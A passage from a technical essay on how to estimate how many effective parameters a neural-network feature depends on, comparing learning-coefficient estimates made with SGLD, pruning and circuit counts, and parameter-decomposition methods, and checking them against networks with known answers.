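A hard threshold in a feature can also inflate the estimate. The loss jumps when a change in the weights moves an input across the threshold, but the gradient does not include these jumps, so they add to the recorded loss without pushing the weights back toward w*. The number of inputs that cross is roughly proportional to how far the weights have moved, which is proportional to 1/√(nβ) along a constrained direction. After multiplication by nβ, the jumps' contribution to the estimate grows as √(nβ) until the movements are too small to carry any input across. Watanabe's theorem does not apply to such features because it assumes a smooth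 loss.

### Choosing the sample size and temperature

To make an estimate less arbitrary, one can measure it at several values of nβ and look for a plateau, a range where it stays level. A plateau appears when there is a wide gap between the strongly constrained directions and the weakly constrained ones. In the column for γ = 100, the estimate passes slowly through 10, the number of steep directions, before the shallow ones begin to contribute. If the curvatures decay exponentially with no gap, there is no plateau, and each tenfold increase in nβ adds about the same number of directions. Timaeus' *devinterp package* includes a tool that sweeps over β and the step size and plots the results.

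Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, found plateaus for whole networks by varying the real amount of training data. They define the learning capacity as

C = −N² · dU/dN

where U is the average loss on new data after training on N examples. Singular learning theory predicts that for large N, U falls toward its limit as λ/N. The capacity then equals λ, so doubling it gives the effective parameter count. To estimate the capacity, they trained networks on datasets of different sizes and measured how quickly the loss on held-out data fell.

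A network with 78,902 weights, trained on 50,000 handwritten digits, had a capacity of 609 ± 560. A network with 298,542 weights, trained on 50,000 small color photographs, had a capacity of 5,805 ± 1,145. For most of the networks, capacity was level at small sample sizes, rose steeply at intermediate ones, and leveled off again at large ones. At small sample sizes, different architectures trained on the same data had the same capacity.

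Chen and colleagues also counted the Hessian eigenvalues above a cutoff that falls as 1/N, and the counts had the same order of magnitude as the capacity. More data therefore do constrain more directions, and the dependence on sample size is not an artifact of SGLD. But their N is the number of examples the network was trained on, and a feature has no training set of its own. We can't infer from a whole network's plateau which nβ to use for one of its features, or whether that feature has a plateau.

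*Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (Takio and Suzuki, 2025) proposes a way to avoid tuning β for conventional statistical models. Watanabe's older method samples at two inverse temperatures and calculates λ from the difference between the average losses, but there is no established rule for choosing these temperatures. Takio and Suzuki keep the average loss at β = 1/log n and replace the other with the loss of a single prediction, made by averaging the model's predictions over its ordinary posterior (β = 1).

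The test used 750 observations from a Poisson distribution, fitted with a mixture of two Poisson distributions, for which λ is 0.75. Watanabe's method had a variance of 0.053 with inverse temperatures of 1/log n and 1.5/log n. Raising the second to 1,000/log n lowered the variance to 0.007 but more than doubled the bias, to 0.058. The new method had a bias of 0.008 and a variance of 0.004. The new method would help less with a feature, because the quantity it replaces serves mainly to estimate the lowest possible loss, which is exactly zero for the functional loss. The test model also had only three parameters.

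Takio and Suzuki compared their method with one by Imai that may be more useful for features. Imai's method estimates λ from the variance of the sampled losses instead of their average. For a quadratic loss, we can derive that doubling Imai's estimate gives the sum of the squares of the terms in the soft count. In the example with γ = 1, this sum is 13 at n = 100 and 108 at n = 100,000, while the average loss gives 28 and 109. The gap between the two estimates equals the rate at which the soft count would rise with the natural logarithm of nβ, so a single run would be enough to show how far an estimate is from a plateau. The losses would have to be computed on all the inputs, because minibatches add variance of their own.

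### Judging a run by its trace

Many researchers choose their settings by looking at the loss trace, a graph of the recorded loss against the step number. Timaeus calls this "more of an art than a science". In the GPT-2 experiment, the researchers also picked settings that produced good-looking graphs.

Lau and colleagues advise running the sampler until the loss stops rising, and warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a significant underestimate. Such a slope is easy to miss. In the example with η = 0.001, the count implied by the loss rises only from 14 to 17 between steps 200 and 400, while random movement along the steep directions typically shifts it by about 5 in either direction. The trace would look almost flat between those steps, even though the count is only about half its final value.

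Problems are easier to detect with some samplers than with others. Hitchcock and Hoogland favor a version of SGLD that uses RMSProp, a technique that adjusts each weight's step size to the recent size of its gradients. If the step size is too large, the trace shows big spikes and the estimates far exceed half the number of weights, which is the highest value λ can have. A similar version based on Adam gets worse gradually, and its traces do not clearly show the problem.

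A flat trace shows at most that the sampler has settled, not that the tolerance is sensible. A long enough run would produce a flat trace for every entry in the table, from 7 to 110. It is safer to choose nβ and γ first, based on how large an error in the feature one is willing to ignore, and to use the traces only to choose the step size and run length. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps should then leave the estimate about the same.

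## Counting the weights or components a feature needs

Researchers can also delete parts of a network and look for the smallest remaining set that is enough to keep the feature. This gives a different kind of count from moving all the upstream weights slightly. The parts can be single weights, neurons, or components that an algorithm has learned from the network.

### Pruning to a feature

Pruning deletes the parts of a network that a feature doesn't need. We first choose which parts can be deleted, what replaces a deleted part (usually zero or its average value) and how much loss of the feature's function to tolerate. The count is the size of the smallest set of remaining parts that keeps the loss within that tolerance. A network with N parts has 2^N subsets, far too many to check, so any set that a search finds gives only an upper limit on the count.

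The number of weights or components a feature needs can be higher or lower than its effective parameter count. Suppose f = (w₁ + w₂)x and both weights are 1, so that f = 2x. Deleting either weight halves the feature, so pruning has to keep both. But f depends only on the sum of the weights, so it has one effective parameter.

Suppose f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. Deleting w₁ changes nothing because it is already 0, so pruning keeps only w₂. But raising w₁ to 0.1 would add 0.1x₁ to the feature, and if x₁ and x₂ vary independently, no change in w₂ could cancel that. The feature therefore has two effective parameters, even though it needs only one weight.

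The counts differ because pruning only tests setting each weight to zero, while the effective count covers every small change to the weights. A feature with 1,000 independent input activations but only one nonzero weight needs one weight and has 1,000 effective parameters. If 1,000 equal weights all multiply the same activation, strict pruning keeps all of them, although there is only one effective parameter.

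The pruning count also depends on whether the remaining weights may adjust. In the first example, if w₂ can rise to 2 after we delete w₁, one weight is enough and the two counts agree. In the second example, the counts still disagree after adjustment because pruning misses a weight that could matter but currently does not.

### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, nearly all the weights are nonzero, and even a simple behavior involves many of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models with far fewer nonzero weights. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of entries they kept, until about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

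They measured a circuit's size by counting its nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one of the numbers that pass between blocks. An edge is a nonzero weight connecting two nodes. A circuit in which one neuron reads one number and writes one number therefore has three nodes and two edges.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks for the models, which were trained on Python code. In each task, the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they gave every node a trainable switch. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so they used the gradient of a smooth curve instead. They trained the switches to reduce both the task loss and the size of the circuit, looking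 for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15. The same procedure could find the circuit for a latent feature if the functional loss replaced the task loss.

At any given task loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP responds to both kinds of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

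The circuit's four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them. The other 32 may affect the same features on other text, so a circuit's size applies only to the task used to define it. Another circuit, which tracks how deeply lists are nested, uses six channels with 283 edges to the rest of the network. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this signal, and the unpruned model did fail on long nested lists. This is good evidence that they had found the computation the model uses.

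A feature with a small circuit can still have a large effective count. Most possible connections in these models have a weight of zero, like w₁ in the second example, and many of these zero weights would alter a feature if they changed. If we let only the nonzero weights vary, the effective count cannot exceed the number of nonzero weights.

Circuit sizes in sparse models also cannot replace counts in existing dense models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes weight-sparse training as interpretability by design, which requires training a new model. These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability. Gao and colleagues did train a few sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they altered the quotation-mark feature in the sparse model and mapped the change to the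 dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other type of quotation mark. The two models seem to share the feature, but the dense model may use many more weights to compute it.

### Splitting weights into components

Parameter decomposition takes an existing dense model and learns a set of components that add up to its original weights, without assuming that the network's natural parts are single weights or neurons. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, introduced the idea in early 2025 with a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each APD component was as large as the whole network, and users had to specify in advance how many components each input needed, which is the quantity they would want to measure.

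Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed both obstacles. Their method, SPD, works like this:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents. Each one reads the activations along one direction and writes the result along another. There can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns.
2. For each input, predict every subcomponent's causal importance, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed), with small networks trained for this purpose.
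3. Multiply each subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1. A needed subcomponent stays intact, while a removable one may shrink by any amount.
4. Run the network with the altered weights and compare its output with the original output.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and the predictions to reduce three things: the difference in output, the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents, and the total importance.

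The count for an input is then the number of subcomponents with an importance above zero.

The random amounts in step 3 make the test strict. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together would count neither. Removing just one changes the output by 3, so SPD counts both.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small networks whose mechanisms they knew. One of these networks compresses its input features into a layer with fewer dimensions than features, then reconstructs them. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all the networks researchers had tested APD on, and in two harder ones that APD could hardly handle.

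### Counts from language models

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a stronger version of the method, called VPD, to a whole four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model. VPD adds a search for the most damaging removals among those the predicted importances allow. It split the model's 24 main weight matrices into 9,972 subcomponents that were in use, and an average token needed 205 of them.

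Each of those 205 subcomponents contains many parameters. A subcomponent of an attention matrix takes 768 + 768 = 1,536 numbers to specify, and one of an MLP matrix takes 768 + 3,072 = 3,840. Together, the 205 contain between about 310,000 and 790,000 numbers, or roughly 1% to 3% of the 28 million weights outside the token lookup.

The counted subcomponents also reproduce the model only loosely. When the model runs on only the subcomponents with an importance above zero, its loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, a level it had reached after about 12% of its training. The remaining subcomponents can also affect the output. A 20-step search for damaging removals among them produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original output, and a 320-step search produced 40.

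How much the removal test matters is clearest for a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the fewest subcomponents that keep this prediction, using three different tests:

| How the search removed the other subcomponents | Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her" under damaging removals |
|---|---|---|
| Completely, all at once | 6 | below 0.0005 |
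| By random amounts | 14 | below 0.0005 |
| By random and deliberately damaging amounts | 150 | 0.443 |

With everything else removed, the set of six gives "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does. The six are enough to produce the word, but removing everything else also removes the computations that favor other words. The set of 150 is closer to a full account of what the model does.

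This is a problem for many circuit counts, because most searches remove everything outside the circuit at once. Gao and colleagues do the same in weight-sparse models, and they acknowledge that replacing nodes with their averages is an imperfect test. They also found that deleting a circuit while leaving the rest intact badly hurts performance, which shows that the circuit is necessary but not that the rest of the model plays no part.

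It is unclear how well VPD works on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) trained it on one weight matrix from each of three models and tested whether the components had recognizable roles. They gave a language model four texts that activated one component and a fifth that activated a different one, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. With VPD's components, the language model was right 37% of the time on GPT-2 small, but only 20% on Gemma-2-2B and 22% on Qwen-3-8B.

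Cao and colleagues' own method scored 68%, 62% and 57%. It pairs each weight component with an activation feature and trains the components to reproduce the output of their own matrix rather than that of the whole model. They fixed the average number of active components at 32 per token before training, so the method does not estimate that number.

Their definition of a component's "write effect" is more useful here. The write effect is the change in a feature's value when one component is removed and the others stay in place. Counting the components whose write effect exceeds a tolerance would give a separate number for each feature. The count could be too low if a feature has backup components, since removing only one of two interchangeable components may have little effect.

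### Decomposing gradients

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, decompose gradients instead of weights. For each input, their method (L3D) measures how far the network's output is from its output on another, randomly chosen input, and takes the gradient of that distance with respect to the weights. It then learns directions in weight space such that each gradient is approximately a combination of a few of them.

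This is close to the gradient rank, but it limits each input to a few directions instead of minimizing the total number. For example, the gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have rank two, but representing them takes three directions if each input may use only one.

On a network that passes five features through two dimensions, L3D found one direction per feature, with a reconstruction error of 19%. The error was 6.4% for a network that computes weighted sums of ten inputs, and 32% for one that squares its five inputs. Chrisman and colleagues also ran L3D with 100 directions on one attention block of a small language model trained on children's stories. Many of the directions had recognizable roles, such as completing "Once upon a time", but the error was 40%, which is too high to treat the number of directions as a count of what the block does.

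In the two small examples from the start of this section, the methods would ideally give these results:

| Count | (w₁ + w₂)x, both weights 1 | w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective parameters | 1 | 2 |
| Single weights needed | 2 | 1 |
| Rank-one components needed | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient directions | 1 | 2 |

L3D matches the effective count because it also depends on the effects of small weight changes. Parameter decomposition matches it only in the first example, where a single component can hold both weights. It doesn't match in the second because there is nothing at w₁ to put in a component.

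### Does the answer depend on the choice of parts?

An obvious objection to removal counts is that they depend on which parts we allow. If the whole network is one part, every feature needs exactly one. Even when the parts are single weights, two networks that compute the same thing can have different counts. Suppose a network computes u₁ = x₁ and u₂ = x₂, and the feature is f = u₁. It needs two weights, one from x₁ to u₁ and one from u₁ to f. Now rotate the middle layer by 45 degrees:

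u₁ = 0.71x₁ − 0.71x₂, u₂ = 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂, f = 0.71u₁ + 0.71u₂

The feature is still x₁ (apart from rounding), but all six weights are now nonzero. We can delete the two weights on x₂ together because their effects cancel, so the feature needs four weights. If deleting any subset of the unneeded weights must also be harmless, the feature needs all six, because deleting only one of the x₂ weights would change it. The effective count is two in both versions, since only the feature's overall coefficients on x₁ and x₂ matter.

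The objection is therefore right about single weights in a dense network, where training does little to favor one rotation over another. It is weaker for a weight-sparse network, because a model with a limited number of nonzero weights does better with the compact version. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports treating single weights in sparse networks as meaningful parts. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have their own explanation, far more than in dense models.

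Parameter decomposition avoids the rotation problem because a rank-one matrix is still rank-one after a rotation. Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether the number of parts it finds depends on how many are available. They ran VPD with between half and four times the usual number of available subcomponents, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For transcoders, which imitate an MLP using a large set of rarely active units, the number in use grew roughly in line with the number available.

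The strict removal test also rules out some meaningless decompositions. For example, a decomposition could give each input its own component that reproduces the right output, so that every input needs only one component. These components would interfere with one another when several were partly switched on, so the decomposition would fail the test.

The count still depends partly on the decomposition method. VPD requires rank-one parts and penalizes those that many inputs need, and a different penalty could produce a different count. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no general measure of how simple a component is. They also don't know how much resistance to damaging removals a good decomposition should have, since demanding too much would count parts that matter only in extremely rare combinations. Effective counts also depend on choices, such as the tolerance and the inputs, but they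 don't require dividing the network into parts.

### When to use each count

The effective parameter count is the better measure of how tightly a feature constrains the weights, or of how much redundancy there is in the weights that compute it. It requires no theory of how the network computes the feature. But it does not show where in the network the computation happens, and a high count may come from weights that are currently zero and have no effect.

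Removal counts help show which parts of a network compute a feature and how long an explanation of it must be. A person can read and test a list of 12 nodes and 9 edges, whereas an effective count of nine would not identify any connections. A search meant to explain a feature should use both damaging and complete removals, because otherwise the explanation will probably leave out most of the computation.

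Knowing the parts also makes it possible to edit them. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent in their language model that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They changed the direction it writes to, and the model began completing emoticons as surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects, even though they had picked an unusually easy case for their edit.

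## Checking estimates against networks with known answers

The direct way to check an estimator is to run it on a network whose effective parameter count we can calculate independently, because a sampler can run smoothly and still give the wrong count.

Networks with known learning coefficients are rare because the exact values are hard to calculate. The calculation requires finding new variables in which the loss near the trained weights becomes a product of powers, such as u₁²u₂⁴, and tracking how the change of variables distorts volume. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable variables always exist, but finding them for a large network is usually impractical. Lau and colleagues note that exact values are known for only a few kinds of model, and that most of this work is decades old.

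Deep linear networks are the most useful exception. They can only compute what a single matrix can, but their loss still has many of the complications found in other networks, because a huge number of weight settings multiply out to the same matrix. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for their learning coefficient that covers any depth and layer widths.

### What Aoyagi's formula gives

The formula, which Furman and Lau restate, needs only the layer widths and the rank r of the product of all the matrices. For M square matrices of size d by d, we can simplify it to

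2λ = r(2d − r) + (d − r)²(M + 1)/(2M)

as long as d − r is a multiple of M. The first term is the number of independent entries in a d-by-d matrix of rank r. The second comes from the directions that the network maps to zero, where several layers can be zero at once and the loss rises very slowly. For d = 100, the effective parameter counts are:

| Rank of the product | 1 matrix (10,000 weights) | 2 matrices (20,000 weights) | 10 matrices (100,000 weights) |
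|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 9,375 | 8,875 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 7,500 | 5,500 |

Adding layers adds weights but never raises the effective parameter count, and lowers it when the rank is below 100. Furman and Lau found the same trend when they applied the formula to random networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers.

Different weight settings can compute the same matrix and still have different counts. Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest count among them.

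### One feature with 210 weights

A network with one output can stand in for a single feature, and a simple one can be worked out by hand. One example has 20 inputs, 10 linear hidden units, and one readout. The first layer W has 200 weights and the readout v has 10. The feature is u₁x₁ + … + u₂₀x₂₀, where each coefficient u_j is the sum over hidden units of v_i·W_ij. If the inputs are independent, with mean zero and variance one, the functional loss is the sum of the squared changes in the 20 coefficients.

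Suppose first that the feature is not zero. At least one readout weight v_i must then be nonzero, so we can set all 20 coefficients to any nearby values by changing only the weights into hidden unit i. Replacing those 20 weights with the coefficients is a smooth, invertible change of variables. The loss is then a sum of 20 squares and does not involve the other 190 variables, so the effective count is 20. The gradient rank is also 20, because the gradient on any input is a combination of the gradients on the 20 inputs that have a single nonzero entry.

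If all 210 weights are zero, the derivative with respect to W_ij is v_i·x_j = 0 and the derivative with respect to v_i is the activation of hidden unit i, which is also zero. Every gradient is zero, so the gradient rank is zero.

The volume gives a different answer. Let each weight vary within a fixed range, and let ρ be the length of the readout v. The loss equals ρ² times the sum of 20 squares s_j², where s_j measures how far the weights from input j extend along v. It is below ε when the 20 numbers s_j form a vector shorter than √ε/ρ. If ρ is less than √ε, nearly any W will do. For a larger ρ, the share of acceptable W is proportional to (√ε/ρ)²⁰. Readouts with length close to ρ take up a volume proportional to ρ⁹, so up to constants the total is

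∫₀^√ε ρ⁹ dρ + ∫_√ε^1 ρ⁹(√ε/ρ)²⁰ dρ = ε⁵/10 + (ε⁵ − ε¹⁰)/10

For small ε this shrinks as ε⁵, so λ = 5 and the effective count is 10. Intuitively, the easiest way to keep the feature close to zero is to keep the 10 readout weights close to zero, which leaves the other 200 free. Aoyagi's general formula also gives 20 for the nonzero feature and 10 for the zero feature.

A feature can also be zero when its readout is nonzero but the first layer cancels it. The argument for a nonzero feature still applies in this case, so the count is 20.

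| Weights | Gradient rank | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Any that give a nonzero feature | 20 | 20 |
| Readout nonzero, feature zero | 20 | 20 |
| Readout zero, W of rank 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Readout zero, W of rank 3 | 3 | 10 |
| All weights zero | 0 | 10 |

A similar integral gives the estimate an exact sampler would produce when all the weights are zero. With γ = 1 and β = 1/log n, the estimate is already 9.97 at n = 100. With γ = 100, it is only 3.2 at n = 1,000. Even with exact theory and perfect sampling, a strong pull toward the starting weights can therefore make the estimate two-thirds too low.

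### Testing SGLD against another sampler and against theory

In Furman and Lau's comparison on a small ReLU network, SGLD agreed closely with MALA, and it was much faster on large datasets. But both estimates were calculated from the sampled losses using the same formula and temperature, so an error in the formula would affect both equally. The agreement shows that using minibatches did not noticeably change the estimates, but it does not show that the estimates were right.

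The comparison with theory used 545 random deep linear networks, ranging from about 1,000 to 100 million weights. The largest had up to 40 layers and widths up to 3,000. Each matrix had a 50% chance of being reduced to a random rank, so that the product of a network's matrices would often have low rank. The estimates followed Aoyagi's values across the whole range of sizes, and did so again when the weights came from ordinary training.

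This is good evidence that the method can work at scale, but it doesn't measure the error exactly, because the networks were at randomly chosen minima, while the theoretical values were the lowest possible for each function. In the 210-weight example, that would mean comparing an estimate with 10 when the true count might be 20. Furman and Lau acknowledge the difference and say they expect the two values to be close.

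Furman and Lau also chose their settings for each size class with the theoretical values available, and write that these values gave them strong feedback on their procedures. The results therefore show that good settings exist for these networks, but not that someone without the answers would find them. Some of Furman and Lau's own runs diverged.

The rescaling test is less demanding than it sounds, because it adjusts each layer's step size to match the layer's new scale. The sampler therefore moves almost as it would in the original network, apart from the pull of γ, so nearly constant estimates are expected. A harder test would require the sampler to find the right step sizes itself.

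Another experiment by Furman and Lau is closer to the problem of measuring a feature. They trained linear networks with five inputs and five outputs, which learned a target matrix one direction at a time. At each checkpoint they used the network's current outputs as the targets for sampling, which is the same idea as the behavioral loss. The estimate rose whenever the network learned another direction, even though each run had only 100 steps. Most of these checkpoints came long before training finished, which suggests that the method does not require a fully trained network.

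### Five samplers at known points

Hitchcock and Hoogland removed the uncertainty about the true values by constructing two kinds of weight settings. "Special" settings have the lowest count for their function, so Aoyagi's formula gives the exact value. These came in four size classes, from 100,000 to 100 million weights. "Generic" settings are arbitrary ones that compute the same function. Finding their exact counts requires solving a series of integer optimization problems, which limited these networks to about 10,000 weights.

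The experiments compared five samplers: plain SGLD, its two adaptive versions based on RMSProp and Adam, and two that give the weights momentum (SGHMC and SGNHT). The results for each step size include the average relative error and the share of runs that failed numerically.

Every sampler reached an average error close to zero at some step size. The two adaptive versions did so over a wider range of step sizes and with less variation between networks. Plain SGLD did so only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its runs diverged.

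The quadratic model of the loss suggests why. The steepest direction sets an upper limit on the step size. At half that limit, a direction with a millionth of the steepest direction's curvature reaches only about a tenth of its final variance in 50,000 steps, so its contribution is also about a tenth of what it should be. Larger steps explore such directions faster and inflate the contribution of the steepest directions, which can cancel the remaining shortfall. But a step size close to the limit for one network exceeds the limit for networks with steeper losses. Adaptive samplers reduce this problem by taking smaller steps for weights with large gradients.

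When comparing features, the order of the estimates may matter more than their size. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore measured how often a sampler ranks two networks correctly, and the adaptive versions again did better over a wider range of step sizes. This is probably easier than ranking features, because networks with different depths and widths can have very different effective parameter counts, while two features in the same layer might differ by only a few percent.

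No sampler was best at both generic and special weight settings. Plain SGLD was accurate at generic settings but consistently too low at special ones. Estimates from the adaptive versions varied less but were systematically too high at generic settings. If one group of features has weights more like the special settings, its true counts are lower than those of other groups. Plain SGLD would exaggerate this difference because it underestimates counts at those settings.

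Hitchcock and Hoogland also ran the samplers on attention heads in a four-layer transformer, where the true values are unknown. The RMSProp version of SGLD gave consistent estimates throughout training, while plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version failed outright, but plain SGLD could return a plausible wrong number without warning.

### Exact answers for small nonlinear networks

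Nonlinear networks with known answers are much smaller. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, give an algorithm that calculates λ exactly for any polynomial loss with two weights. They applied it to networks that replace ReLU with a power such as x² and repeat one 2-by-2 matrix in every layer. The matrix's entries are θ₁ + θ₂, θ₁² (twice) and θ₂².

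With one layer, and both weights at zero, the loss behaves like

(θ₁ + θ₂)² + 2θ₁⁴ + θ₂⁴

The first term keeps θ₂ close to −θ₁ and contributes 1/2 to λ. Along the line θ₂ = −θ₁, the loss grows as the fourth power, which contributes another 1/4. The exact count is therefore 1.5. With five layers and squaring in between, the algorithm gives 3/62, or about 0.048.

SGLD's estimates were too low in every run that finished. The error was 9.7% with one layer and 75.2% with five, and the largest networks caused numerical failures. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used the same settings throughout and note that the method is sensitive to them. The runs also look too short, because in 10,000 steps of size 10⁻⁵ the noise would move an unconstrained weight by only about 0.3, while γ = 1 would eventually let it spread to about 1. These results are a reason to be cautious about fixed settings, but they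 don't prove that SGLD cannot handle nonlinear networks.

A somewhat larger example comes from *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026). It has one input, one output and four hidden units that apply tanh, a smooth S-shaped function:

f(x) = (1 + θ₁)·tanh((1 + θ₂)x) + a₁·tanh(b₁x) + a₂·tanh(b₂x) + a₃·tanh(b₃x)

All eight parameters are zero, so the first unit computes tanh(x) and the other three are unused. The Hessian has rank two, from θ₁ and θ₂.

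The effective count is higher, and we can find an upper limit by describing part of the acceptable region. In this part, θ₁ and θ₂ can each move by about √ε, which together contributes a factor of ε to the volume. For the unused units, every a can range freely, every b stays below ε^(1/6), and a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ stays below √ε. The limits on the b's give a factor of ε^(1/2), and the condition on the sum gives another ε^(1/3). The remaining terms involve products such as a₁b₁³, which are then no larger than about √ε. The volume of this part is therefore proportional to ε^(11/6). The whole acceptable region is at least as large, so the effective count is at most 11/3, or about 3.7, and a sampler that returned five or eight would be wrong.

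Since this network has a single output, it could also serve as a test feature. It would show whether an estimator can detect unused units that the gradient rank ignores, while counting them only in part.

### Trained networks with partly known answers

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested how estimates change as a task becomes harder. One experiment used linear networks with 100 inputs, r hidden units and 100 outputs. Their true effective count is r(200 − r), the number of independent entries in a 100-by-100 matrix of rank r. The estimates followed a quadratic curve of the right shape, but the coefficients of its two main terms were about 14% and 13% too small. Together, these terms give about 6,600 effective parameters at r = 50 instead of 7,500.

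The results for polynomials were much further from theory. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients, and with enough data the effective parameter count should be d + 1. The estimates were lower, especially when the inputs covered a narrower interval. Lakkapragada's suggested explanation, that different coefficients may give the same function on a limited interval, is wrong because two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points.

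A finite tolerance explains the pattern better. On inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, x²⁰ is never larger than about 0.000001, so even a very large change in its coefficient barely affects the loss. The curvature for that coefficient is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, far below the cutoff of about 0.01 that γ = 1 and β = 1/log n would give for the 500 data points. The count also can't exceed the number of data points, 500, although Lakkapragada tested degrees of up to about 1,000. Features that depend on weakly varying activations would raise the same problem.

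Modular addition is a popular test because researchers understand how small networks do it. The network receives two whole numbers below a prime p and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by p. Lakkapragada's work builds on an earlier experiment, which found that the estimate grows linearly with p. There, networks that learned the rule had estimates within a factor of two of an idealized prediction. Networks that had to memorize a random operation had higher estimates, which grew roughly with the square of p, like the number of answers they had to store.

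The same networks often learn several circuits that each do the addition. At the largest prime in the experiment, they learned between four and seven circuits, but the estimates differed by only about 10%, so the LLC does not simply count circuits. The researchers argue that a Hessian count would grow with the number of circuits if a weight change had to preserve all of them, and would fall to zero if it had to preserve only one. The small variation in the LLC fits their theory, but the theory describes an idealized network, so it can't show whether the estimates were exactly right.

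For image classifiers, researchers can predict only the direction in which the estimates should change. *Estimating effective dimensionality of MNIST models* describes networks that each learned to distinguish a set of handwritten digits, with set sizes ranging from two to ten. The two architectures tested each had about 120,000 weights, and every network was trained on the same number of examples. The estimates rose about linearly with the number of digits and were usually lower for the convolutional network, whose design already suits images. Badly matched settings produced negative or extremely high values. Lakkapragada found a similar linear trend for networks that compress and reconstruct data of increasing dimension. An estimator that always missed half of the effective parameters could still produce such trends.

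Other researchers use the LLC to detect when a network learns something new. A 2026 experiment tested this on a small ReLU network that squeezes several features into two dimensions. In textbook training, the effective rank of the network's weights stays level at about 1.81 and then jumps to 2. Only about a quarter of 20 training runs with different random seeds followed this pattern. When there was a clean jump, the LLC estimate was higher at the jump than at random points in the same run.

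However, the estimate also drifted when the network had no transition. With less sparse inputs, the network kept two features, but the estimate drifted about three times as much as in the standard setup. This is evidence against treating a change in the LLC as a sign that a circuit has formed. It doesn't test whether the estimated count is accurate, because the true count could also change for other reasons during training.

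### What carries over to a latent feature

A feature is in one respect an easier case than an ordinary network, because its functional loss contains no label noise. Most of the deep linear tests also have no label noise, and the 210-weight example fits the definition of a feature exactly.

The deep linear tests are much less informative about weakly constrained directions. Furman and Lau drew each input independently from between −10 and 10, and used a million examples for the larger networks. With that many examples and γ = 1, the cutoff in the soft count is about 0.000014. If the 210-weight feature had a readout of length one and received inputs like these, all 20 of its constrained directions would have curvatures of at least 67, millions of times the cutoff. Activations in a language model, however, vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. Good results on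 networks with large curvatures are therefore weak evidence about features whose curvatures lie on both sides of the cutoff.

These tests also do not cover attention, hard thresholds or rarely active features. The evidence supports using an adaptive sampler and checking several step sizes, but it does not provide an error margin for an estimate on a GPT-2 feature.

Even an accurate count would measure how this particular network stores the feature. Furman and Lau give an example with one weight w, which mixes a simple function f₁ with a complicated one f₂:

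w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x)

At w = 1, the network computes the simple function and has an effective count of 1. At w = 0, it computes the complicated function, but the loss grows as w¹⁶, so the count is only 1/8. Furman and Lau consider this example contrived and think the weights of real networks behave more like a program than a mixing dial. Still, a test for features should compare the estimate with the count for the given weights, not with how complicated the feature seems.

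### Designing a test for single features

All the tests above measure whole networks. A test for individual features would start with a network built so that we know how many effective parameters each feature depends on. Bushnaq asked for toy cases of this kind in response to the GPT-2 experiment.

One could place ten copies of the 210-weight network side by side, each reading its own 20 inputs and producing one of ten features. If every feature is nonzero, each has 20 effective parameters out of the 2,100 weights in the layers up to that point. A direction that mixes all ten features equally has 200 effective parameters. This direction can stand in for a random direction in the test, and its correct count is also known.

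The settings would decide whether an estimator could see the difference. For a mixed direction of length one, all the curvatures are ten times smaller than for a single feature. If each feature's 20 curvatures are equal, the soft count gives:

| Cutoff, relative to a single feature's curvatures | One feature | Equal mixture of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.8 | 181.8 |
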